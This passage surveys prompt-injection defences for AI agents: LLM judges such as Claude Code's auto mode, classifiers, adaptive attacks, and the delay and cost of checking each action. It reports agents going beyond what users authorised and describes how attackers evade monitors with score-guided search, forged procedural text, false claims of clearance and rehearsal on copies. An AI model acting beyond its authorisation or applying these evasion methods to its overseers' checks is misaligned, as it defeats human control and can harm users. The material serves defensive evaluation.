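The largest set of real actions comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a judge replaces the human who would otherwise approve the coding agent's actions. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding.

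On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more of the dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the share the judge missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

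Most of those 52 cases probably involved no attacker, so they don't measure how well the judge stops prompt injection, but the reason for the misses is still relevant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history. Hu's judges had similar trouble deciding whether to accept a claim of authorisation.

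Even with a false positive rate as low as 0.4%, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous and the judge caught 83% of those, about 17% of its alarms would be real. Anthropic makes this tolerable by limiting the disruption from each alarm. The software gives the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, and a human gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

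*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the judge does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure alone doesn't show this, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the blocks were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 checked actions.

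Human reviewers may miss far more attacks than a judge does. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is very large. Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A judge that sends every alarm to a person could therefore make that person less likely to notice a real attack.

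Anthropic strengthened the judge after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it. The main change was to give the judge more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false positive rate with this result, so the 0.4% rate applies only to the earlier version.

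### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

Some errors occur because the judge lacks a fact it needs and can't work out by reasoning. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that checks only an agent's sequence of operations and raises an alarm when the sequence matches a leak of data from memory. In tests on 13 models, it flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that emails secrets to a thief. The detector can't tell them apart because it doesn't check the recipient's address, which is the only difference.

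A judge that reads the full text of an action can face the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that coding agents run. A command to clean up and rebuild a project may delete only temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, because its effect depends on instructions in a separate file. The researchers created 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but called harmless code. Judges that relied on the text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

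Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment and gives the judge a short report of what changed. If the judge rejects the changes, Caper undoes them. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked one of the 102 safe twins. Caper and auto mode were both tested with the same recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge, so a better model can't explain Caper's advantage over auto mode. Giving the judge a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, whereas reporting the observed effects reduced both.

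Caper works because software can undo changes to local files. It switches off outside network access during the trial because nothing can recall data once it has left. Paying the supplier's invoice has the same limit. The accounts agent cannot send the money provisionally to see who receives it, and a trial run that ended before contacting the bank would show only the account number the judge already had.

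## What happens when the attacker adapts to the detector

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from fixed attacks, in which the planted text was written in advance and never revised. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text to get past the particular defence in use. Detectors that stop nearly every fixed attack often stop far fewer adaptive ones. How many they stop depends on what the attacker can see and how many times they can try.

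### Why a detector is itself a target

A detector has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker always controls part of its input. The attacker can add excuses or false statements that do nothing to the agent but change the judge's verdict. Attackers already try this outside research. The internet company Cloudflare reports in *Adversarial deception* (2026) that in March 2026 it found programs on its platform with hidden text meant to manipulate the AI in its detection systems. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, treats attacks on the judge as a category of their own.

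The detector's answers can also help the attacker, especially if they include a score. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only "blocked" is essentially searching at random.

The attacker's text has to get past the detector and still make the agent follow it, and a change that helps with one may hurt the other. How much a detector protects the agent therefore depends on how hard it is to find text that does both.

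### Search guided by the detector's score

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. Four were detectors that screen text: the Protect AI classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor. A fifth, MELON, re-runs the agent's step without the user's request.

For these five, the researchers used 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from *AgentDojo*. A language model proposed a version of the planted text, software tried it on the complete defended agent, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how close the attempt came to succeeding. The first model then received a selection of earlier attempts with their results, including the detector's confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm, but no weights or gradients. Each scenario allowed up to 800 queries.

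The table compares this search with a single fixed attack template:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
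| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, but agents using it completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as undefended agents. Some of its resistance may come from blocking a lot of text. Protect AI's classifier reduced legitimate task completion by as much and stopped few adaptive attacks. PromptGuard interfered little with legitimate tasks, but it barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack.

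The GPT-5 Mini results show why a low success rate for fixed attacks can be misleading. Without a detector, the fixed template never succeeded against this model, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The researchers left some attacker goals out of the 81% figure for Protect AI because its classifier removed the secret that the attacker was trying to steal, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the classifier made attacks easier.

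### Attacks that read like office procedure

The search succeeded mainly because the winning texts seldom looked like attacks. Many left the user's request in place and presented the attacker's action as a routine step in fulfilling it, such as a record that company policy required or a confirmation that had to come before the agent could finish.

Real companies have policies and confirmation steps like these, and agents are supposed to follow many of them. As with the supplier's notice, a genuine procedure and a forged one can have the same wording. A detector that flagged all such text would therefore block much legitimate work, and Nasr and colleagues note that the detectors' false positive rates were already high.

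Without human guidance, the attacker's search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Combining several detectors didn't stop it either. One likely reason is that the classifiers learned from similar collections of known attacks, so a text that resembles none of those examples can pass every classifier.

### Detectors that depend on a hidden test

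Known-answer detection relies on a test question instead of looking for suspicious wording, but it can still miss polite attacks. A correct answer doesn't prove that the item is clean, because a model can answer the question and also follow the planted text. The test detects injections through the model's susceptibility to them, and the attacker can manipulate that susceptibility because the same model reads both the question and the planted text. The planted text can lead the model to behave normally during the test and follow the attacker afterwards. Keeping the expected answer secret doesn't prevent this, because the model needs the answer, or the means to produce it, in order to pass.

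Nasr and colleagues tested a version called Data Sentinel, whose developers had trained its detector specifically to resist adaptive attacks. The attacker was a language model trained through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the probabilities that the models gave to the desired outputs. This attacker therefore also had more information than the detector's verdict alone. It got past the detector in every case, and the target model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. Its early attempts scored badly, but its scores rose sharply once it found a few texts that partly worked and began refining them.

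MELON failed for a similar reason. It relies on planted text having the same effect with and without the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it happened to find texts that worked only alongside the real request. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, so keeping the design secret helped somewhat.

### Human testers

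Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they learned whether each attempt succeeded.

In the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A defence that withstands one skilled tester may therefore still fail when many people attack it.

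### Attackers who can only count successes

A real attacker may never see a detector's score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences against an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask for. The attacker plants one text in something that many users' agents read, such as a hotel review, and learns only how many times it worked. An attacker who diverts payments to their own account could learn this by checking the account.

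The number of users a text works for provides much of the information that a score would. One success or failure reveals little about a text, but a text that works for six users out of ten is evidently better than one that works for two. A language model started from published attacks, and in each round it looked at the best results so far, suggested what kind of defence might be present, and wrote a new version. It had only six rounds for each target.

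With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time when there was no defence. The detectors brought that down, but not to the levels that the fixed attack suggested:

| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool outputs. The attacker was much less successful against a stronger agent, with a success rate of only 4.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash defended by PIGuard. PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the share of attack-free tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

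These rates are much lower than the 71% to 94% that Nasr and colleagues reached against detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues describe that earlier attacker as having access to model weights, but its search against detectors used only scores and alarms. Ma and colleagues' attacker had less feedback and a far smaller budget, and the agents and tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much hiding the score protects an agent.

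The benchmark also sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. The adaptive attack against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list. In the to-do list case, the planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction, because ordinary-looking data can determine what the agent does. Paying an invoice falls between these cases, since the user chooses the action but leaves the account number to a document.

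### Adaptive search against newer judges

The agents and classifiers in those tests are fairly old by late 2026. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on identical attack texts. Five were general models acting as judges, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that autumn. Two were classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions the developer has defined and generates no text.

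Jev and the five general models caught between 95% and 98% of openly harmful injections that had not been adapted to the detector, and flagged none of the 100 clean items. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% of the injections and flagged 5% of the clean items. The modern judges did well, but these attacks were relatively easy to recognise because they stated the harmful action outright.

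The researchers didn't run an adaptive search on injection detection. They ran it on two related tasks, blocking harmful requests and recognising phishing emails. The search added phrases from a list of nine and kept those that moved the judge towards approval, using at most eight queries per item. For harmful requests, they chose the 50 blocked ones closest to the threshold, so the results probably overstate how often the search would work on a typical request:

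| What the attacker sees, harmful requests | Successes against Jev, out of 50 | Successes against GPT-6 Astra, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's probabilities | 5 | 11 |
| Only the decision | 4 | 14 |

Hiding the probabilities didn't make the search less successful, but successful searches against Jev took a median of six queries instead of four. For searches this short, hiding the score seems only to delay the attacker slightly. The phrases came mostly from attacks already known to work on general models, so the comparison favours Jev.

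GPT-6 Astra also changed its decision on 7.5% of identical requests when they were repeated, so some of the 11 or 14 successes may reflect the judge's inconsistency more than anything the search learned. An attacker benefits either way, because repeating a blocked request may get it through.

Phishing is closer to the supplier's notice, because no single phrase makes an email fraudulent. With no attack on the judge, GPT-6 Astra caught 64% of phishing emails, and the three GLM models, from another developer, caught 77% to 81%. The adaptive search then got 13 to 20 of 50 emails past GPT-6 Astra, and 6 or 7 past Jev.

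Fixed text claiming that an earlier check had cleared the email was also effective. With the strongest combination, GPT-6 Astra missed 33% of the emails it had previously caught, while the GLM models missed only 8% to 11%. Text that claimed only an administrator's approval had almost no effect on Jev. False claims that the email had been cleared were more effective, perhaps because they directly address the question the judge has to answer. The forged approvals in Louck's memory benchmark exploited a similar weakness.

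Adding one sentence that described the email as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. A similar statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2 in the injection test, raising the share it flagged from 66% to 100%. An attacker who tunes a text to evade one detector can therefore make the text easier for another to catch.

### One attempt and many

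The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as the quality of any one attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios. After each failure, the attacking model saw the defender's response and the scorer's verdict and could try again, up to 15 times. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts. It was a model with a task to protect rather than a separate detector, but a detector that judges each item independently has no such memory either.

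In 945 contests, attackers succeeded on their first attempt 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly different range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

In a separate test, attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no record of them succeeded in none, so having 15 tries does not by itself explain the attackers' success. Against each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone, though in three times as many contests.

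Some developers now publish attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports the figures from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes later results on a benchmark of indirect injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that earlier model from a test by the security company Gray Swan.

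| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
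| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed, and this calculation tends to overestimate it.

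By the same arithmetic, safeguards can look better over one attempt than over many. On coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, a reduction of about 70%. If attempts were independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would be nearly 100% without safeguards and about 88% with them. In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts by only about a quarter. These figures cover each system's safeguards as a whole and don't isolate the effect of a detector.

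Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 8.0% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These figures don't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded, which matters more to anyone facing a persistent attacker.

Results from different system cards may not be comparable either. All 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, yet the later Opus 4.8 had the 7.03% single-attempt rate just mentioned. Either the test became harder or the later model was weaker in this respect, and the published percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

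Still, the best recent models are much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. However, the developer ran the evaluation, and zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

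### The case for detectors as partial protection

Supporters of detectors can accept all of these results and still argue that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks and make others harder, and that real attackers seldom get the feedback that researchers do. How well these arguments hold depends largely on whether the attacker can privately test and revise the text on a copy of the system before using the finished version on the real target.

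There is good evidence that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in some tests, and the judges that Li and colleagues tested caught nearly all openly harmful injections. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence. Opportunists who copy old attacks from the internet don't rehearse, so rehearsal doesn't directly weaken a detector's protection against them. However, once somebody publishes an attack that works, people with no skill can use it too, so that protection may weaken over time unless the developer keeps updating the detector.

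Detectors make attacks harder, but often not by much. In the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to a first success rose from 13 with no defence to between 20 and 46 with a detector. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, especially against PIGuard. In the human contest, MELON had a much larger effect. The share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. PromptGuard and Protect AI produced no such drop, and the success rate was usually higher with them than without, probably because the submissions came from people with different skill or practice.

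An attacker who rehearses can easily afford a few dozen extra queries. The full search against Jev, covering 50 requests, cost Li and colleagues about five cents and took 200 seconds. The same search against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds. Developers want detectors fast and cheap enough to check everything an agent does, which also makes attacking them quick and inexpensive. An attacker can download an open classifier such as PromptGuard, run it without limit and compute gradients from its weights.

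When the attacker can't rehearse, a detector's biggest advantage is probably that the attacker gets little feedback. An outsider who plants text on a web page may wait weeks to find out whether it worked, and may never learn why it failed. Failed attempts also leave evidence, so a company that notices several alarms from one source can block that source. A model can also defend itself better if it remembers earlier attempts. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started fresh each time, and in 17 of 54 against one that remembered the previous rounds.

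Attackers can remove most of this advantage by rehearsing on their own copy of the system, where they can see every verdict and fail as often as they like without alerting the target company. Their first attempt on the real system then uses text they have already refined, so the low single-attempt success rates in system cards may not apply.

The attack's success then depends on how accurate the copy is. Jain and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models by replaying successful ones unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other models. Transfer was also uneven. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large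 public contest that also found attacks hard to transfer between open models and leading commercial ones.

Having to guess which model and detector a company uses therefore puts an attacker at a real disadvantage, but attackers who target a widely sold product avoid this because they can usually buy it themselves. A per-model judge makes it easier to build a copy of the defence, since identifying the agent's model also identifies the judge's, although the attacker may still have to guess the judge's prompt and threshold. Keeping such details private is worthwhile, but attackers without them still reached a 76% success rate against MELON.

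Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected early on that a filter that works 99% of the time isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is a serious problem for an agent that can transfer large sums of money, since one success may justify a lot of practice, but few people would bother to practise attacking an agent that sorts newsletters.

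The supplier fraudster doesn't need to test the attack first, or even know that a detector exists, to get past one that checks only the wording.

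## The delay and price of judging every action

Even a judge that made no mistakes would slow an agent down and raise its running costs, because the judge is usually a second language model that has to finish its check before the agent can act.

### What happens during one call

The request first travels to the model's provider, where it may wait in a queue. The model then reads its input, which contains the judge's instructions and whatever context the developer includes. Finally, it writes a verdict one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. The time for one call is roughly

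t = N + R/a + W/b

Here N is the time spent on the network and in the queue, R and W are the numbers of tokens read and written, and a and b are the model's reading and writing speeds in tokens per second. Models read much faster than they write, so shortening the verdict often saves the most time.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guard models on the same type of graphics card. One wrote 78 tokens per check on average and took 1.57 seconds. The other, Llama Guard 3, wrote three tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The agent's own step took 3.75 seconds, so the longer check added about 42% to it. The longer output includes a reason for the verdict and, in doubtful cases, a question for the user. With only the word "unsafe", a person would have to review the whole case to find out what was wrong.

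Failed calls add to the average delay. If 2% of calls fail and the software waits 10 seconds before trying again, retries add about 0.2 seconds per check, or 10 seconds over 50 checks. A user would notice an occasional long pause.

### Fifty actions at two seconds each

If the agent waits for the judge before each of n actions, then

added delay = n × t

If each judge call takes 2 seconds, judging 50 actions adds 100 seconds. At 3.75 seconds per step, the agent alone would need a little over three minutes, so judging would extend the task to nearly five minutes.

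The delay is shorter when the agent proposes several actions at once, because the judge calls can run in parallel. *TomasuLLM* (2026) treats tool calls this way, modelling an agent's running time as the sum, over all turns, of the model's response time and the time of the slowest tool call in that turn. Judging five actions in parallel would add about 2 seconds instead of 10, although the developer would still pay for five calls.

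The price of the calls is

price = n × (R × r + W × w)

where r and w are the provider's rates for reading and writing a token. This assumes that R stays the same, but a judge that reads the agent's full history has more to read at every step. If the first check reads R₁ tokens and each action adds g more, the total is

tokens read = n × R₁ + g × n(n − 1)/2

Rates vary widely between models. As an illustration, suppose that a provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, that the first check reads 3,000 tokens, and that every verdict is 80 tokens long:

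| What the judge reads | Tokens read over 50 checks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The same 3,000 tokens each time | 150,000 | $0.17 |
| The full history, growing by 1,000 tokens per action | 1,375,000 | $1.40 |
| The full history, with a 90% discount on repeated text | 1,375,000 | $0.20 |
| Only the user's messages and the tool calls, growing by 100 tokens per action | 272,500 | $0.29 |

With the full history and no discount, a task of 100 actions would cost about $5.29, nearly four times as much as one of 50.

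The discount in the third row comes from prompt caching, in which the provider stores and reuses its earlier processing of text the model has already read. Caching works only if each request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so the developer has to put fixed instructions first and new material last. Caching doesn't shorten the time the model takes to generate its output.

The setup in the last row resembles the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and all tool outputs from the record before it goes to the judge. This keeps the input short, but as with AlignmentCheck, the judge never receives the web page that supplied a false account number.

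### What a microsecond rule check leaves out

Louck timed a judge call at roughly 2 seconds and a check by an origin-based rule at 1.3 microseconds, which makes the rule about 1.5 million times faster. *Soteria* (2026) likewise reports negligible overhead per check for its monitor, which compares tool calls with written specifications. The monitor can even save time by stopping invalid calls early, so the agent doesn't have to recover from them.

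The 1.3 microseconds cover only the final decision. The rule depends on each item's origin, so software must first authenticate the channel the item came through, label the item on arrival, and carry the label along whenever the agent summarises the item or passes it to a tool. Louck's design needs no model call for these steps, so they should add little delay, but developers have to build and maintain them for every tool the agent uses.

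The time users spend on confirmations could matter more. Under Louck's rule, the user must approve an action when its key value, such as an account number, came from an untrusted source and the company's trusted sources haven't confirmed it. If a share c of n actions needs approval and each answer takes s seconds, the total delay is n × c × s seconds. With answers that take 20 seconds, the rule is no faster than a 2-second judge once one action in ten needs approval. Louck leaves open how often real work would require a confirmation. Frequent requests also lead to what Willison calls confirmation fatigue, where people approve actions without really checking them.

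A system can also be slow even when its rules are fast to check. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 26.6 seconds per task for *CaMeL* and 4.3 seconds for *Progent*. Both enforce rules, but *CaMeL* uses one model to plan and another to handle untrusted content. *Soteria* also depends on a planning model. Its agent completed 60.0% of tasks on an airline customer-service benchmark with up to eight planning retries, but an average of 50.8% when the researchers allowed only three to save time and money.

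### What CAITLYN's inspections cost

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the delay and dollar cost of checking what an agent reads. Each inspection covers one text, such as a web page or tool result, as it enters the agent's context, rather than a proposed action. An agent that reads three pages before making one payment therefore needs three inspections.

CAITLYN first runs scripts that search for known attack patterns, which takes about 0.01 seconds. If none of them matches, it sends the text to a language model in two parallel calls with different instructions, and it flags the text if either call does. The ranges below cover four sets of attacks:

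| Detector | Seconds per inspection | Dollars per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| CAITLYN | 2.1 to 2.5 | 0.00031 to 0.00036 |
| Single judge | 3.7 to 5.0 | 0.00068 to 0.00083 |
| Single judge with worked examples | 4.7 to 6.8 | 0.00082 to 0.00104 |
| Trained classifier | 0.05 to 0.07 | No model fee |

Fifty CAITLYN inspections would therefore cost less than two cents but take about two minutes if the agent waited for each one. The price is far below the $1.40 in the earlier example, mainly because each inspection covers one text rather than the agent's growing history. For a short text and an inexpensive model, the delay is the bigger problem.

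In a separate run, the same two-call design took 5.17 seconds and cost $0.00100 per inspection. Each call took 2.4 to 2.7 seconds on its own, so running them in parallel saved almost no time. Liang and colleagues attribute this to queueing at the provider, which handled both calls. They don't explain why the price nearly tripled, but fewer of the calls may have received a caching discount.

They also give times and costs for five agents, but these describe complete task runs. The following figures are for attacks adapted from *AgentDojo*:

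| Agent | Seconds per run, without and with CAITLYN | Dollars per run, without and with CAITLYN |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 9.4, 10.9 | 0.0047, 0.0050 |
| Codex | 12.8, 12.8 | 0.0034, 0.0030 |
| Pi | 7.1, 5.4 | 0.0005, 0.0004 |
| Hermes | 12.4, 11.7 | 0.0069, 0.0035 |
| OpenClaw | 14.9, 13.9 | 0.0094, 0.0094 |

Three of the agents finished sooner with the defence than without it. When CAITLYN detects an attack, it stops the run before the agent calls more tools, which can save more time than the inspection takes. A harmless task has no attack to stop, so inspection only makes the user wait longer.

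### Judges for a live service

A developer can shorten the wait by choosing a faster model. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested this for chatbots run by Singapore's public service. Their judge fills in a fixed form in which it classifies the request, rates the possible harm, challenges its first answer and then gives a verdict.

The test set had 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks that a language model had written and refined. The table shows some of the results:

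| Detector | Seconds per prompt | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.04 | 15.7% | 40.3% |
| Protect AI | 0.04 | 39.6% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 | 73.6% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 2.02 | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.04 | 78.6% | 97.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 | 89.3% | 83.5% |

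Singapore's government uses the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite version in production. It was more than twice as fast as GPT-5.1 and caught more of the attacks, but it also raised many more false alarms. The percentages imply 30 false alarms on the 770 harmless prompts, compared with three for GPT-5.1. If an agent ran 50 checks per task at the same error rates, and the errors were independent, the faster judge would raise at least one false alarm in about 86% of harmless tasks, and GPT-5.1 in about 18%.

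These results may not carry over to agents. The prompts came from chatbot users, and many of the attacks asked for harmful information, whereas an agent's judge has to assess tool outputs or actions. The two small classifiers did badly here partly because the attacks relied on invented stories and false contexts, which PromptGuard 2 wasn't designed to detect. Model size is also an unreliable guide to speed, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, was the slowest of those tested.

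Paying for more computation didn't reliably help. When Le and colleagues turned on the models' internal reasoning, the F1 score, which combines the two accuracy columns, fell for every model. They also combined judges that ran in parallel, which means the user would wait only for the slowest judge but the developer would pay for all of them. The best group of three scored 0.901, compared with 0.880 for the best single judge, and adding any fourth judge to that group made it worse.

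Liang and colleagues ran CAITLYN with nine models on the same attacks. A case cost $0.0002 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $0.0844 with Claude Fable 5, about 420 times as much. Attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and never with Claude Fable 5, but three models that cost less than a cent per case also let no attacks through. Each model served as both agent and judge, so the test doesn't show how well a cheap judge would protect an expensive agent.

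### Calling the judge less often

Developers can also use a judge only where it is likely to matter. Suppose that only 10 of the 50 actions are consequential. Judging just those reduces the delay from 100 seconds to 20. If a classifier that takes 0.04 seconds checks each of the 10 first and refers one in ten to the judge, the expected delay falls to 2.4 seconds:

added delay = m × (t₁ + e × t₂)

Here m is the number of actions checked, t₁ and t₂ are the times the classifier and the judge take, and e is the share of checked actions that the classifier refers to the judge.

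Sequeira and colleagues combine both savings in Agent-Sentry, which is unrelated to AgentSentry. It skips calls that only retrieve information. For calls that change or send something, a small classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their values with the agent's past behaviour, and a second check looks for values that are both familiar and from a trusted source. The judge is used only for decisions that are still unclear, which were 3.1% of the total. The average task had two calls to check. Using the judge for both took 2.4 seconds, while the full system added about 0.07 seconds.

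On tasks like those it had learned from, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, about the same as the judge alone. On a set of unfamiliar tasks, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. The low cost therefore depends on having many records of the same agent doing similar work.

Checking only consequential actions also misses other damage. An injection can make the agent give a false answer without taking any of those actions. It can also plant a memory if the developer doesn't count saving a note as consequential. In the supplier example, the judge would then not see the false account number until the agent proposed the payment.

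Putting a cheap detector first creates a different weakness, because the judge never checks an injected item that the detector confidently classifies as clean. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by choosing detectors separately for each item. Their system, SCOUT, finds similar past items, predicts which detectors will be right, and combines those detectors' votes. It uses a GPT-4o judge when the vote is uncertain or when it predicts that every cheap detector will fail.

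On 450 test items, SCOUT took 395 seconds, compared with 656 for judging every item. It missed 6.3% of attacks, while the judge alone missed 11.8%, because some small detectors were better than the judge at particular kinds of attack. But SCOUT wrongly flagged 7.2% of clean items, compared with 2.1% for the judge. A faster setting took 87 seconds but wrongly flagged 20.5% of clean items. More than half of the test items were attacks, so the time saved could be quite different for an agent that reads mostly harmless text.

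Anthropic's two-stage judge uses the same model for both stages and saves time by skipping the reasoning for most actions. The first stage writes only one token, and the second stage reasons only about the actions that the first one flags. The second stage can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed.

### Judging while a reversible action runs

If an action can be undone, the software can start it while the judge is still deciding. The two together then take as long as the slower one. A 3-second test run and a 2-second judge call would finish in 3 seconds instead of 5.

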